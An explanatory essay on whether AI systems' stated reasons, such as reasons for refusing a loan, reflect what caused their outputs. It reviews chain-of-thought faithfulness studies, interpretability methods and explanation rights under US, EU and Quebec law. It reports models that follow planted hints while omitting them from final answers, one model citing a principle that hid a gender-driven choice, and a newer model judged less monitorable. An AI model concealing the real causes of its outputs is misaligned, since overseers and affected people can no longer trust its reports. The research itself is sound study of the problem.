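Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose trained numbers anyone can download, and 498 questions. The procedure was:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Count the hint as influential if the model switches to that answer.
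4. In those cases, have another language model judge whether the chain of thought relies on the hint to reach its answer.

He also used a second measure. Software searched each chain for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three language models judged the chains that contained none. The two measures gave these results for the five hints that consisted of added text:

| What the hint claims about the wrong answer | Cases where the hint changed the answer | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
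|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone found it through unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap is largest for the professor's opinion, likely because many chains mentioned it and then presented the answer as the result of independent reasoning. The keyword search would accept such a chain, but the judge would not. The judge's question is the right one for the first condition, because a chain can mention a factor without naming it as a cause.

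By the judge's measure, the overall rate was 69.7 per cent, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Larger models did not reliably do better. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8 per cent, almost double its rate in the Anthropic study. Young suggests this is because his hints were more explicit, his judge defined acknowledgement more broadly, and the model may have changed between the studies. These percentages depend heavily on the set-up, so they are not fixed properties of the models.

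The applicant may never see the chain of thought. In a rougher keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the chains but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. He interprets the gap as systematic suppression. It may partly be brevity, because the prompt called for exactly one answer and didn't require a justification. Either way, a lender who copies only the final answer into a letter could leave out the cause given in the chain of thought.

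Planted hints are artificial, and a chain of thought that mentions the hint could still omit something else. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looks for inconsistencies on ordinary test questions without hints. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, then "yes" again when asked whether it is shorter, with a different argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and something other than the stated facts probably pushed the model towards "yes". Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

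Newer models will not necessarily improve on this. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that an observer is less able to detect what the model is doing from its chain of thought.

### Do stated reasons help to predict a model?

Reasons that sometimes omit a cause can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. This test is close to Buijsman's requirement that an explanation also be right about a case with a different output.

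In one of their tasks, a model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The observer then predicts the model's answer for a real patient who differs in at most two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

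If the observer is right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the score is 0.09/0.30, or 30 per cent. A score of zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they misled the observer.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with scores between 11 and 37 per cent. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when the other model was stronger. The researchers infer that a model's explanations draw partly on information about itself that an outsider lacks. If so, its stated reasons are more than good guesses about what a sensible system would do.

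But 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Gender therefore decided the outcome, and an explanation that met the first condition would have named it instead of hiding it behind a principle.

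Such cases were not typical of the misleading explanations. When the models predicted people's incomes, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading if the two cases differed in education, and about 1.25 times as likely if they differed in occupation. Differences in sex, race or age had practically no effect. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the most relevant inputs. That is less sinister than hiding bias, but a minimalist explanation has to get those inputs right.

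All five observers were language models, and people may not benefit as much. Participants in the insulin study predicted a system's behaviour no better when they had explanations. Better average predictions also don't show that the reasons given for a particular refusal are correct. Asking for reasons can also affect the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites experiments in which a request for an explanation made a model's predictions less accurate, so a model may behave slightly differently when it is asked to explain a decision than when it only makes one.

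### How an attribution graph works

Researchers can also look for causes inside the network. In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for drawing attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps between a prompt and one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

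A language model has two main kinds of component. Attention moves information from one position in the text to another, and units called neurons process the information at each position. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons explains very little. The researchers therefore take these steps:

1. Train a more readable replacement for the neurons. It learns to reproduce their combined output with a larger set of features, 30 million for Haiku, of which only a few hundred are active at any token. Training penalises both inaccurate copying and the use of many features at once.
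2. Label the features by reading the texts that activate them. One might respond to Texas, another to words that rhyme with "grab it".
3. Run the prompt through the replacement model. Keep the original model's attention as it was, and add a correction wherever the replacement's result differs from the original's. The output is now identical for this prompt.
4. Calculate the links. The link from one feature to a later one is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. Links can be positive or negative, and together they determine whether the later feature becomes active.
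5. Remove the features and links that contribute little to the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.
6. Group features with similar roles, suppress or replace one group in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph also links Dallas directly to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model's answer changed to "Sacramento". This test is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, not the original.

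A medical example comes closer to meeting the minimalist standard. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and raised liver enzymes, and asked for one further symptom to check. The model answered "visual disturbances" and wrote that the case strongly suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Consistent with this, the graph showed that her pregnancy and, to a lesser extent, her blood pressure activated features for pre-eclampsia, which wasn't mentioned in the prompt, and that these activated features for its other symptoms. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model asked about appetite instead, which would help diagnose a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

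This meets both conditions unusually well. The graph ranks the responsible elements, the intervention supports it, and medical knowledge independently explains why those elements matter. Another medical graph was less helpful. When the model suggested asking a tired, breathless man about chest pain, the features for acute heart problems received only weak input from his symptoms. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model was comparing diagnoses or responding to something else.

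### A plausible reason that is not faithful

The best-known mismatch between a stated reason and a trace concerns a simple sum. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

The graph contains no such procedure. Two paths work in parallel:

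- One estimates the size of the answer. Features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" activate a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- The other finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, and this activates "the sum ends in 5".

The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the paths together favour that answer without the model having to carry a 1.

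Interventions support this account, though not in every detail. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit but kept the same rough estimate of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although by the same logic it should have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading too much into such numbers.

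Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model's stated method of addition differs from its real one because the model learned them separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training texts and to add through repeated adjustments to its internal numbers, so the explanation need not match the method.

The example is less damaging to the minimalist account than it appears. The reply correctly identifies the numbers that mattered, and they obviously mattered because the question asked for their sum. The reply is also partly right about the role of the final digits. Its claim about carrying is false, but carrying is part of the mechanism, which the minimalist account doesn't require an explanation to describe. However, if "elements" includes internal steps, as some of Da Silva's wording allows, the reply fails the first condition.

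The false part could still do harm, because someone who believed it would expect the model to make the mistakes children make, such as forgetting to carry the 1 and answering 85. A lender who wanted to meet the minimalist standard would do better to leave out the model's account of its own procedure and report only the inputs.

### What the traces miss

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved, and the researchers chose the published examples from their successes. Because the method fails on most prompts, a lender using it could not promise an explanation for every loan it refuses.

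Ameisen and colleagues give several reasons for these failures. The most serious is that the method takes attention as given. Their example is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but it leaves out how the model recognised that 1945 was correct, which is most of the explanation for its answer.

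The corrections in the third step also have no readable content, and on unusual text they can make up most of the graph. The graphs normally show only active features, so they miss cases where the output depended on a feature staying inactive. For example, Haiku has features for declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why Haiku invented a fact about someone, researchers may need to know why the features for declining stayed inactive.

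The replacement model may also work differently from the original. When the researchers changed features in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged considerably over many layers. Their interventions usually changed whole groups of features at the layer where the effect was largest, which makes a positive result easier to get. People also choose the labels and groups. Even for addition, where every case is easy to check, the researchers at first mislabeled the "6 + 9" feature as "the sum ends in 5".

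Later work deals with some of these problems. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) adds explanations of attention to the graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper, introduces a method that finds what caused the model's attention from a single run, without a replacement model. Researchers from EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other organisations have replicated and extended the original work in a project published by Neuronpedia, a platform for this kind of research. Replication matters because most of the case studies are by Anthropic's researchers, studying the company's own models.

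### Which internal states can a model report?

Recent research may help explain why stated reasons are informative in some cases and wrong in others. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduces a method called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the method finds a pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later in the text. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts, so the patterns represent things the model could put into words in many contexts. When applied to the model's activity at one point in a text, the lens gives a ranked list of words.

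Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step like this, swaps produced the expected new answer 70 per cent of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

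These reportable patterns make up a small part of the model's activity but have a large effect on its answers. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split the internal representation of each concept into a reportable part, which accounted for 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping only the reportable part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped only the remainder.

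Much of the model's processing doesn't depend on the reportable patterns. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens had shown "Spanish" during all three tasks, but only the first two answers depended on that pattern.

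This is a problem for self-explanation, because a concept the model can report may not have driven the output, and the model may be unable to report the information that did. Addition may be an example. In a longer calculation, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed the intermediate results 21 and 42 and then the answer, 49, in the right order. A model might therefore be able to report its intermediate results but not how it calculated each one. Nobody has shown that this is why Haiku described carrying the 1.

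The lens suggests candidates for the first condition, but a word on its list becomes a credible cause only after a swap changes the output. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues regard it as approximate and incomplete. It also does not supply the reasons the second condition requires, because the reason "spider" should matter is a fact about spiders rather than about the model.

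### What could the lender tell the applicant?

For a one-word refusal, the lender can meet the first condition without looking inside the network. It can start with the elements of the file that the model gives as reasons, change them alone and in combination, and run each version many times. It also has to change elements the model didn't mention, such as the applicant's name and address, because the experiments with hints show that a model's stated reasons can leave out influential elements. If the refusals depend on her income, debt and missed payment and on nothing else the lender tries, those are the elements most likely responsible.

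The second condition is harder to meet for a language model than for a model trained on the lender's own loans. A language model may have learned to consider missed payments from what people write about lending, including advice, complaints and fiction, and the lender usually can't tell which texts mattered. The lender can still look for a real-world reason in its own records, and the model's fluent explanation can't replace that check.

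## Which laws ask for explanations of this kind?

When the lender's model refuses the applicant, laws in the United States, the European Union and Canada partly determine what goes in the refusal letter. Most of their wording resembles the minimalist account's first condition, about which elements mattered, and much less of it resembles the second, about why they mattered.

### Principal reasons in US credit law

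The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The statement must be specific and "indicate the principal reason(s)". As the trade association America's Credit Unions points out in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a lender can't just cite its internal standards or policies. It also can't just say that her credit score was too low to qualify.

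The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes an official commentary on these rules. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It sets no fixed number of reasons, but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It also says lenders don't have to describe "how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". For example, a lender may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

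This covers which inputs mattered, but not why. The refused applicant's letter could list only "income, existing debt, payment history". It wouldn't have to mention that a missed payment suggests trouble keeping up, or even that she had missed one. She might wonder whether the lender objected to a missed payment or to a payment history that was too short.

The commentary also requires a lender to disclose the actual reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant may not see what it has to do with creditworthiness. A letter giving that reason could therefore be lawful even if it fails the second condition. It would be unlawful to replace the car's age with a more sensible-sounding factor. This is a good safeguard against explanations that are plausible but not faithful, because it bars lenders from choosing a reason for how convincing it sounds.

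Regulation B is stricter than the minimalist account in two ways. It makes a US lender provide the explanation, while Da Silva requires only that someone be able to give it. Its commentary also requires the lender to accurately describe the factors it actually used, while Da Silva accepts the elements "most likely" to be responsible. A lender that relies on an estimate from LIME or SHAP therefore takes the risk that the estimate is wrong.

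The commentary also covers decisions that involve both software and people. If an applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score, and the lender can't substitute a loan officer's summary. If she passes that stage but an officer refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If her score is borderline and the officer decides against her, they must come from both.

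### Choosing the reasons by comparison with an average

The commentary allows various methods for choosing the principal reasons and describes two. Both assume that the lender awards points for each factor and adds them up. The lender in our example could put its rule in that form:

- Two points for an income that is not low.
- One point for debt that is not high.
- One point for having missed no payments.

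It approves anyone with at least two points, which gives the same decisions as L ∧ (H ∨ M) for all eight possible records. The refused applicant has no points.

Under either method, the lender finds the factors on which she fell furthest below an average. One method uses the average for all applicants. The other uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. Suppose that 10 per cent of applicants have low incomes, 10 per cent have high debt and 10 per cent have missed a payment, all independently. Since she scored zero on everything, her shortfall on each factor equals the group's average:

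| Comparison group | Shortfall on income | Shortfall on debt | Shortfall on payment history |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Applicants with exactly two points | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Compared with all applicants, her main problem is income. But nine out of ten people who only just passed, with exactly two points, also have low incomes, so compared with them her main problems are her debt and her missed payment. If the lender counted people with three points as "slightly above" the pass mark too, her main problem would again be income.

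As with SHAP, the result depends on the baseline, but here an official text approves both baselines in advance. The choice makes no difference if the letter lists all three factors. It matters more when a model has dozens of inputs and the letter has room for four reasons. If the lender used the narrower comparison group and gave only two reasons, it would leave out income, the only problem whose removal alone would have gotten her the loan.

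A neural network does not assign separate points to each factor, so a lender using one needs another way to divide the result among the factors. The commentary allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either method it describes. A lender could argue that Shapley values calculated against an average applicant qualify, but it would have to show that the results are substantially similar.

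### What is left of the guidance on complex algorithms?

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with credit decisions based on complex algorithms. The CFPB later summarised it as saying that lenders must explain their specific reasons for refusing credit, even if they use black-box models that make those reasons hard to identify. CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that ticking a reason on the agency's sample form is enough only if that reason is specific and was a principal one.

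Neither circular is in effect. The CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. A summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault gives general reasons for the withdrawals, such as reducing the compliance burden. These reasons do not depend on what the two circulars said about algorithms.

The regulation still requires specific principal reasons, and the commentary still requires them to be the factors that the lender actually scored. Neither makes an exception for models that are hard to understand. The Federal Reserve's parallel version of Regulation B, in a CustomsMobile copy checked for updates in August 2026, still explains that a lender can't satisfy the rule by ticking the closest factor on a sample form's list. A lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit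 references".

Lenders therefore no longer have an explicit warning about AI, but the obligation behind it still applies. A lender that can't tell which factors led its model to refuse someone still can't lawfully write the letter explaining the refusal.

A more recent change limits what applicants can do with the reasons they receive. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, since 21 July 2026 the regulation has no longer included the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice because of its effect on a protected group. The new rule's other main changes concern special-purpose credit programmes and lenders who discourage applications, not refusal notices, so an applicant can still learn that her length of residence counted against her. But if she suspects that this factor mostly excludes people of her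 ethnic group, she can no longer use Regulation B to challenge it on that ground alone.

### The European right to "meaningful information"

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. That phrase could mean anything from a list of inputs to the full source code. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed the range in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

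The case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she was not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment, and the company went to court, claiming its method was a trade secret.

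The company had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This explanation met neither minimalist condition. If every element has the same weight, the weights don't show which ones lowered her score, and the company gave no reason why any of them should bear on her ability to pay. The explanation may also have been false, since the information she received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite.

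An expert appointed by a court in Vienna thought that CK should receive at least:

- the personal data used for each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value she was given for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

To let her check all this, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

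The Court of Justice instead held that the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The company has this duty even if the process is complex.

The Court requires an explanation that is concise and intelligible enough for the person receiving it, so a company can't just hand over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step. She needs the explanation to exercise other rights in the GDPR, including the rights to give her point of view and to contest the decision. A complete causal story, the most demanding standard on the scale described earlier, could therefore fail this test if the company presented it in full to someone who could not follow it.

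The Court suggested a more useful explanation. The company could tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, and a national court could find that sufficient. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the loan applicant's could be three sentences long. With a higher income, she would have got the loan. She would also have got it with neither the high debt nor the missed payment. Removing only one of those two problems would have made no difference.

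Those sentences cover almost everything about how the rule applies to her, and the lender can write them without disclosing a formula. But the Court didn't specify which changes a company has to report, so the lender might still mention only her income.

The judgment requires more than the first condition does in one respect, because "procedure and principles" covers how the company used the data as well as which data mattered. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, states explicitly that CK must be able to understand how her data were used. The judgment may require less in another respect, because a list of the data a company used can include many items that had no effect on the outcome.

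The second condition is harder to find in the ruling. The Court quotes official guidelines under which a company should find simple ways to describe "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on". The word "or" suggests the criteria can be enough. If CK's address lowered her score, the company would have to tell her that it used her address and how, but it wouldn't clearly have to explain why someone living there should be less likely to pay €10 a month. Yet she might need that explanation to contest the decision, since she could hardly dispute that she lived there. The Court's account of the right's purpose therefore supports something like the second condition, even though the wording of its ruling doesn't require it.

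### The "main elements" of a decision under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The duty falls on the deployer, which is the organisation using the system. It applies if all of these are true:

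- The deployer based its decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act.
- The decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person.
- The person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III includes credit assessment. Article 86 excludes one category in that annex, critical infrastructure, which the law firm Steptoe describes as safety components in areas such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity. EU or national laws can create further exceptions. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

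Despite that last limit, Article 86 adds something to the GDPR when a person makes the final decision with the help of an AI system. The Court of Justice has confirmed that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, but that right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Before the Court's ruling and the EU's adoption of the Act, an opinion piece published by AlgoSoc argued that Article 86 would be of doubtful value if the GDPR already contained such a right, though it could still be useful.

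In Da Silva's account, the "elements" are those responsible for the AI system's output, whereas in Article 86 they are the elements of the deployer's decision. Suppose a loan officer sees the model's recommendation to refuse an applicant, notes that she has no guarantor, and refuses her. The lender could claim that the main elements of the decision were the recommendation and the missing guarantor. On that reading, the applicant would never find out that the recommendation depended on her income, debt and missed payment.

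A stricter reading is more convincing, because she learns very little about why she was refused from an explanation that stops at "the model advised against it", and it is hard to call such an explanation meaningful. But even the stricter reading supplies only the first condition, which inputs mattered, because Article 86 does not mention reasons why the main elements should count.

It is also unclear whether people can use this right yet. The AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, as the law firm White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to the National Law Review, the Omnibus postpones these obligations to 2 December 2027 for uses including credit assessment.

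The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so an applicant could argue that the delay doesn't affect it and that her right began on 2 August 2026. The lender could reply that Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and that the rules for classifying systems that way are in section 1 of Chapter III, which the Omnibus postponed. Both arguments have some support in the structure of the Act. A cautious lender would prepare now to give explanations, but an applicant can't be sure of getting one under Article 86 before December 2027.

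### Reasons and factors in Canada

Quebec's privacy law for businesses comes closest to mentioning both conditions. Since September 2023, section 12.1 has required a business to tell people when it makes a decision about them based exclusively on automated processing of their personal information. If they ask, it must also tell them which personal information it used and give "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters that led to the decision". They can also submit observations to an employee who is able to review the decision.

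The principal factors correspond to the first condition. The law lists the reasons separately, so they are presumably something more than the factors, and an applicant could argue that the lender has to tell her why a missed payment counts. But these are reasons that "led to the decision", so the lender could answer that its model refused her because her record matched a pattern in past loans. That would be a training reason, and the lender could give it without claiming that the pattern makes sense or is fair to her.

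Canada's federal government proposed a similar duty in Bill C-27, which would have covered predictions and recommendations as well as decisions. Its wording was weaker because it required an organisation to give either the reasons or the principal factors, so a list of factors would have been enough. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the government ended the parliamentary session.

### Who checks whether the explanation is true?

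CK's case shows how little a right to an explanation can achieve without enforcement. An Austrian court ruled in her favour on 23 October 2019, and its decision became final. When she asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, the city refused, saying the company had already explained enough, although the company had given her nothing new since the ruling. She had to sue again. The Court of Justice ruled on what the company had to tell her more than five years after her first victory, and the court in Vienna has to decide the dispute itself.

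The Vienna court had worried that the right would be worthless if companies could give false explanations that no one could check. The Court of Justice dealt with part of this problem by requiring the company to explain the procedure it actually applied, including why the result it gave CK differed from the one behind the refusal. If the company claims that some information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much CK may see. A country can't exclude trade secrets from the right of access as a general rule, as Austrian law did. But the Court didn't adopt the expert's proposal to give CK other people's scores, so she may still have to rely on an official to check whether the explanation is true.

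Similarly, a US applicant who is given "payment history" as a reason can't check it against the model. The commentary requires lenders to give accurate reasons but doesn't tell them to test those reasons, for example by rerunning an application with one entry changed.

| Law | Who must explain? | Must they name the elements? | Must they say why the elements count? | Does anyone test accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
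| Regulation B (United States) | Lenders that refuse credit | Yes, the specific principal reasons | No | The reasons must be accurate, but the commentary prescribes no test |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) (EU) | Organisations responsible for decisions made solely by automated processing, on request | Yes, the data used, with the procedure and principles applied | Not clearly | An authority or court can examine information that the company wants to keep secret |
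| AI Act, Article 86 (EU, starting date disputable) | Deployers of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III | Yes, but as elements of the decision, which may not include the model's inputs | No | Article 86 prescribes no test |
| Section 12.1 (Quebec) | Businesses that make decisions exclusively by automated processing, on request | Yes, the principal factors and parameters | Arguably, because it lists "reasons" separately | Section 12.1 prescribes no test, but an employee can review the decision |

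## Is the standard too weak?

Most of these laws require a lender to name the elements behind a refusal, but few give anyone a way to test the answer. The minimalist account also requires plausible reasons, but its wording would still make it easy for a careless or dishonest lender to give an inaccurate explanation. Other critics think that even an honest minimalist explanation omits things people need, such as the rule that combined the elements or a justification for using them.

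### Vague words and hidden inputs

"General account", "most likely" and "plausible" all lack a threshold. Suppose a lender has five rival hypotheses about which input led to a refusal, with probabilities of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent. The lender could report the first because it is the most likely, even though it is probably wrong. Da Silva presumably wants more, since he writes of "high probabilities" when he describes tools that might fail his standard, but he doesn't say how high.

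A lender can also hide an input that mattered without saying anything false. Suppose it adds a fourth input, P, for postcodes where many people have defaulted, so the rule for refusal becomes L ∧ (H ∨ M ∨ P). A second applicant has a low income and lives in one of these postcodes, but has neither high debt nor a missed payment. The lender tells him it refused him because his income is low, which leaves less money for repayments. His income was responsible and the reason is plausible, but he never learns that the model would have approved him if he lived outside those postcodes.

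A numerical threshold could catch this. The lender would keep the inputs named in the explanation at his values, draw the others from the general population, and count how often the model still refuses. If each of the four problems affects 10 per cent of people independently, the results are:

| Inputs named in the explanation | Share of records the model still refuses |
|---|---|
| Postcode | 10% |
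| Low income | 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% |
| Low income and postcode | 100% |

A regulator that required 95 per cent would reject the lender's explanation. The regulator could also stop the lender from hiding the postcode among forty harmless inputs by making it drop any input that isn't needed to stay at or above 95 per cent. Even then, the original applicant's missed payment could be missing from her explanation, because her low income and high debt are enough to reach 100 per cent. To prevent that, the lender would have to report every short list that passes, including the one with low income and the missed payment.

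How likely an explanation must be to be correct depends on how much harm it would do if it were wrong. Let p be the probability that the explanation is correct, b the benefit if it is correct and c the harm if it is wrong, both compared with giving no explanation. Giving the explanation is worthwhile if pb > (1 − p)c, or p > c/(b + c). An applicant given a wrong explanation might spend a year paying off the wrong debt. If that makes c three times as large as b, p must be above 75 per cent. For a song recommendation, c might be a quarter of b, and p would only have to be above 20 per cent.

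Some medical ethicists also think the standard should depend on how a system is used. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review of arguments about AI systems that support medical decisions, reports the view that the required level of explainability depends on a system's risk and how much it automates. On the same view, developers should almost always disclose the origin and type of the data and how they trained the system.

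Plausibility is harder to quantify. A lender might tell one applicant that her many past loans show a dependence on credit, and another that his short borrowing record shows a lack of experience with it. Each reason is plausible alone, and only someone who reads both will notice the inconsistency. A regulator could require lenders to check their reasons against past loans and to give consistent reasons to different applicants. *Explainability Through Systematicity* argues for this kind of consistency, and for using as few principles as possible, because an endlessly inventive system could produce a new principle whenever someone rejected the last one.

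The vagueness of Da Silva's sentence is therefore a good reason not to copy it into a regulation. Vagueness is a weaker objection to the account as a definition, because no single threshold would suit both loans and songs.

### Would a mechanism explain more?

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook object that most explanation methods answer one narrow question for one audience. These methods can show which features influenced an outcome, but not how the system works as a whole. Kästner and Crook want researchers to study a trained network as biologists study an organism, by identifying what they call its functional organisation, meaning its working parts and how those parts act together.

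CLIP is a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP can classify the apple as a phone. A heat map could show that the label was responsible, but not why the network relied on the writing instead of the fruit. Researchers found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures and to written words. Knowing this, they could predict the same mistake for other objects and labels. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this type of mistake.

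The lender's model has only three yes/no inputs, so eight runs are enough to find out which applicants it refuses, and knowing the mechanism would add nothing to that. Knowing the mechanism could help if the model read scanned bank statements. Suppose researchers found that the printed word "salary" and a regular monthly payment activated the same internal feature. The lender could then foresee that a customer might raise her apparent income by having a friend send her money with "salary" as the reference, a case its test records might never include.

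Finding mechanisms takes a lot of work. Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah and colleagues investigated curve detection in an image classifier called InceptionV1:

1. They generated images that strongly activated particular neurons, and used them to sort the neurons in the first five layers into families.
2. They traced the connections back from the neurons that responded to curves, to see which earlier neurons contributed.
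3. They tested the curve neurons on natural and artificial images, to rule out the possibility that these neurons detected only certain curved objects.
4. One of them built a copy of the circuit by setting its weights by hand, and it responded much like the original.

The circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few English sentences can describe what it does. Even so, all this work explained only how the network detects curves, an early step in recognising anything.

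Kästner and Crook reply that patterns recur within a network, so researchers don't have to examine every parameter, and that discoveries about one model may carry over to others. They even see the delay as an advantage, because it would give politicians and the public time to react before organisations adopt a high-stakes system. But they also accept that existing methods can be enough to explain particular outputs, and that finding mechanisms may be worth the effort only when the stakes are high. This concession gives a defender of the minimalist account most of what she needs, since the applicant wants to know about one refusal, though a regulator deciding whether to allow the model has to think about new applicants.

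### Why keep an opaque model at all?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to post hoc explanations altogether. "Explanations must be wrong," she wrote in 2019, in a passage Páez quotes in *Axe the X in XAI*. If an explanation were completely faithful to what the model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. She concludes that organisations should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones.

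The loan example suits her argument well. If an analyst finds that the lender's network gives the same decisions as L ∧ (H ∨ M) for all eight possible records, the lender could replace the network with the rule. If the rule matches on only seven records, anyone with the eighth will get a false explanation. In both cases, the applicants would be better off if the lender had used a readable rule from the beginning.

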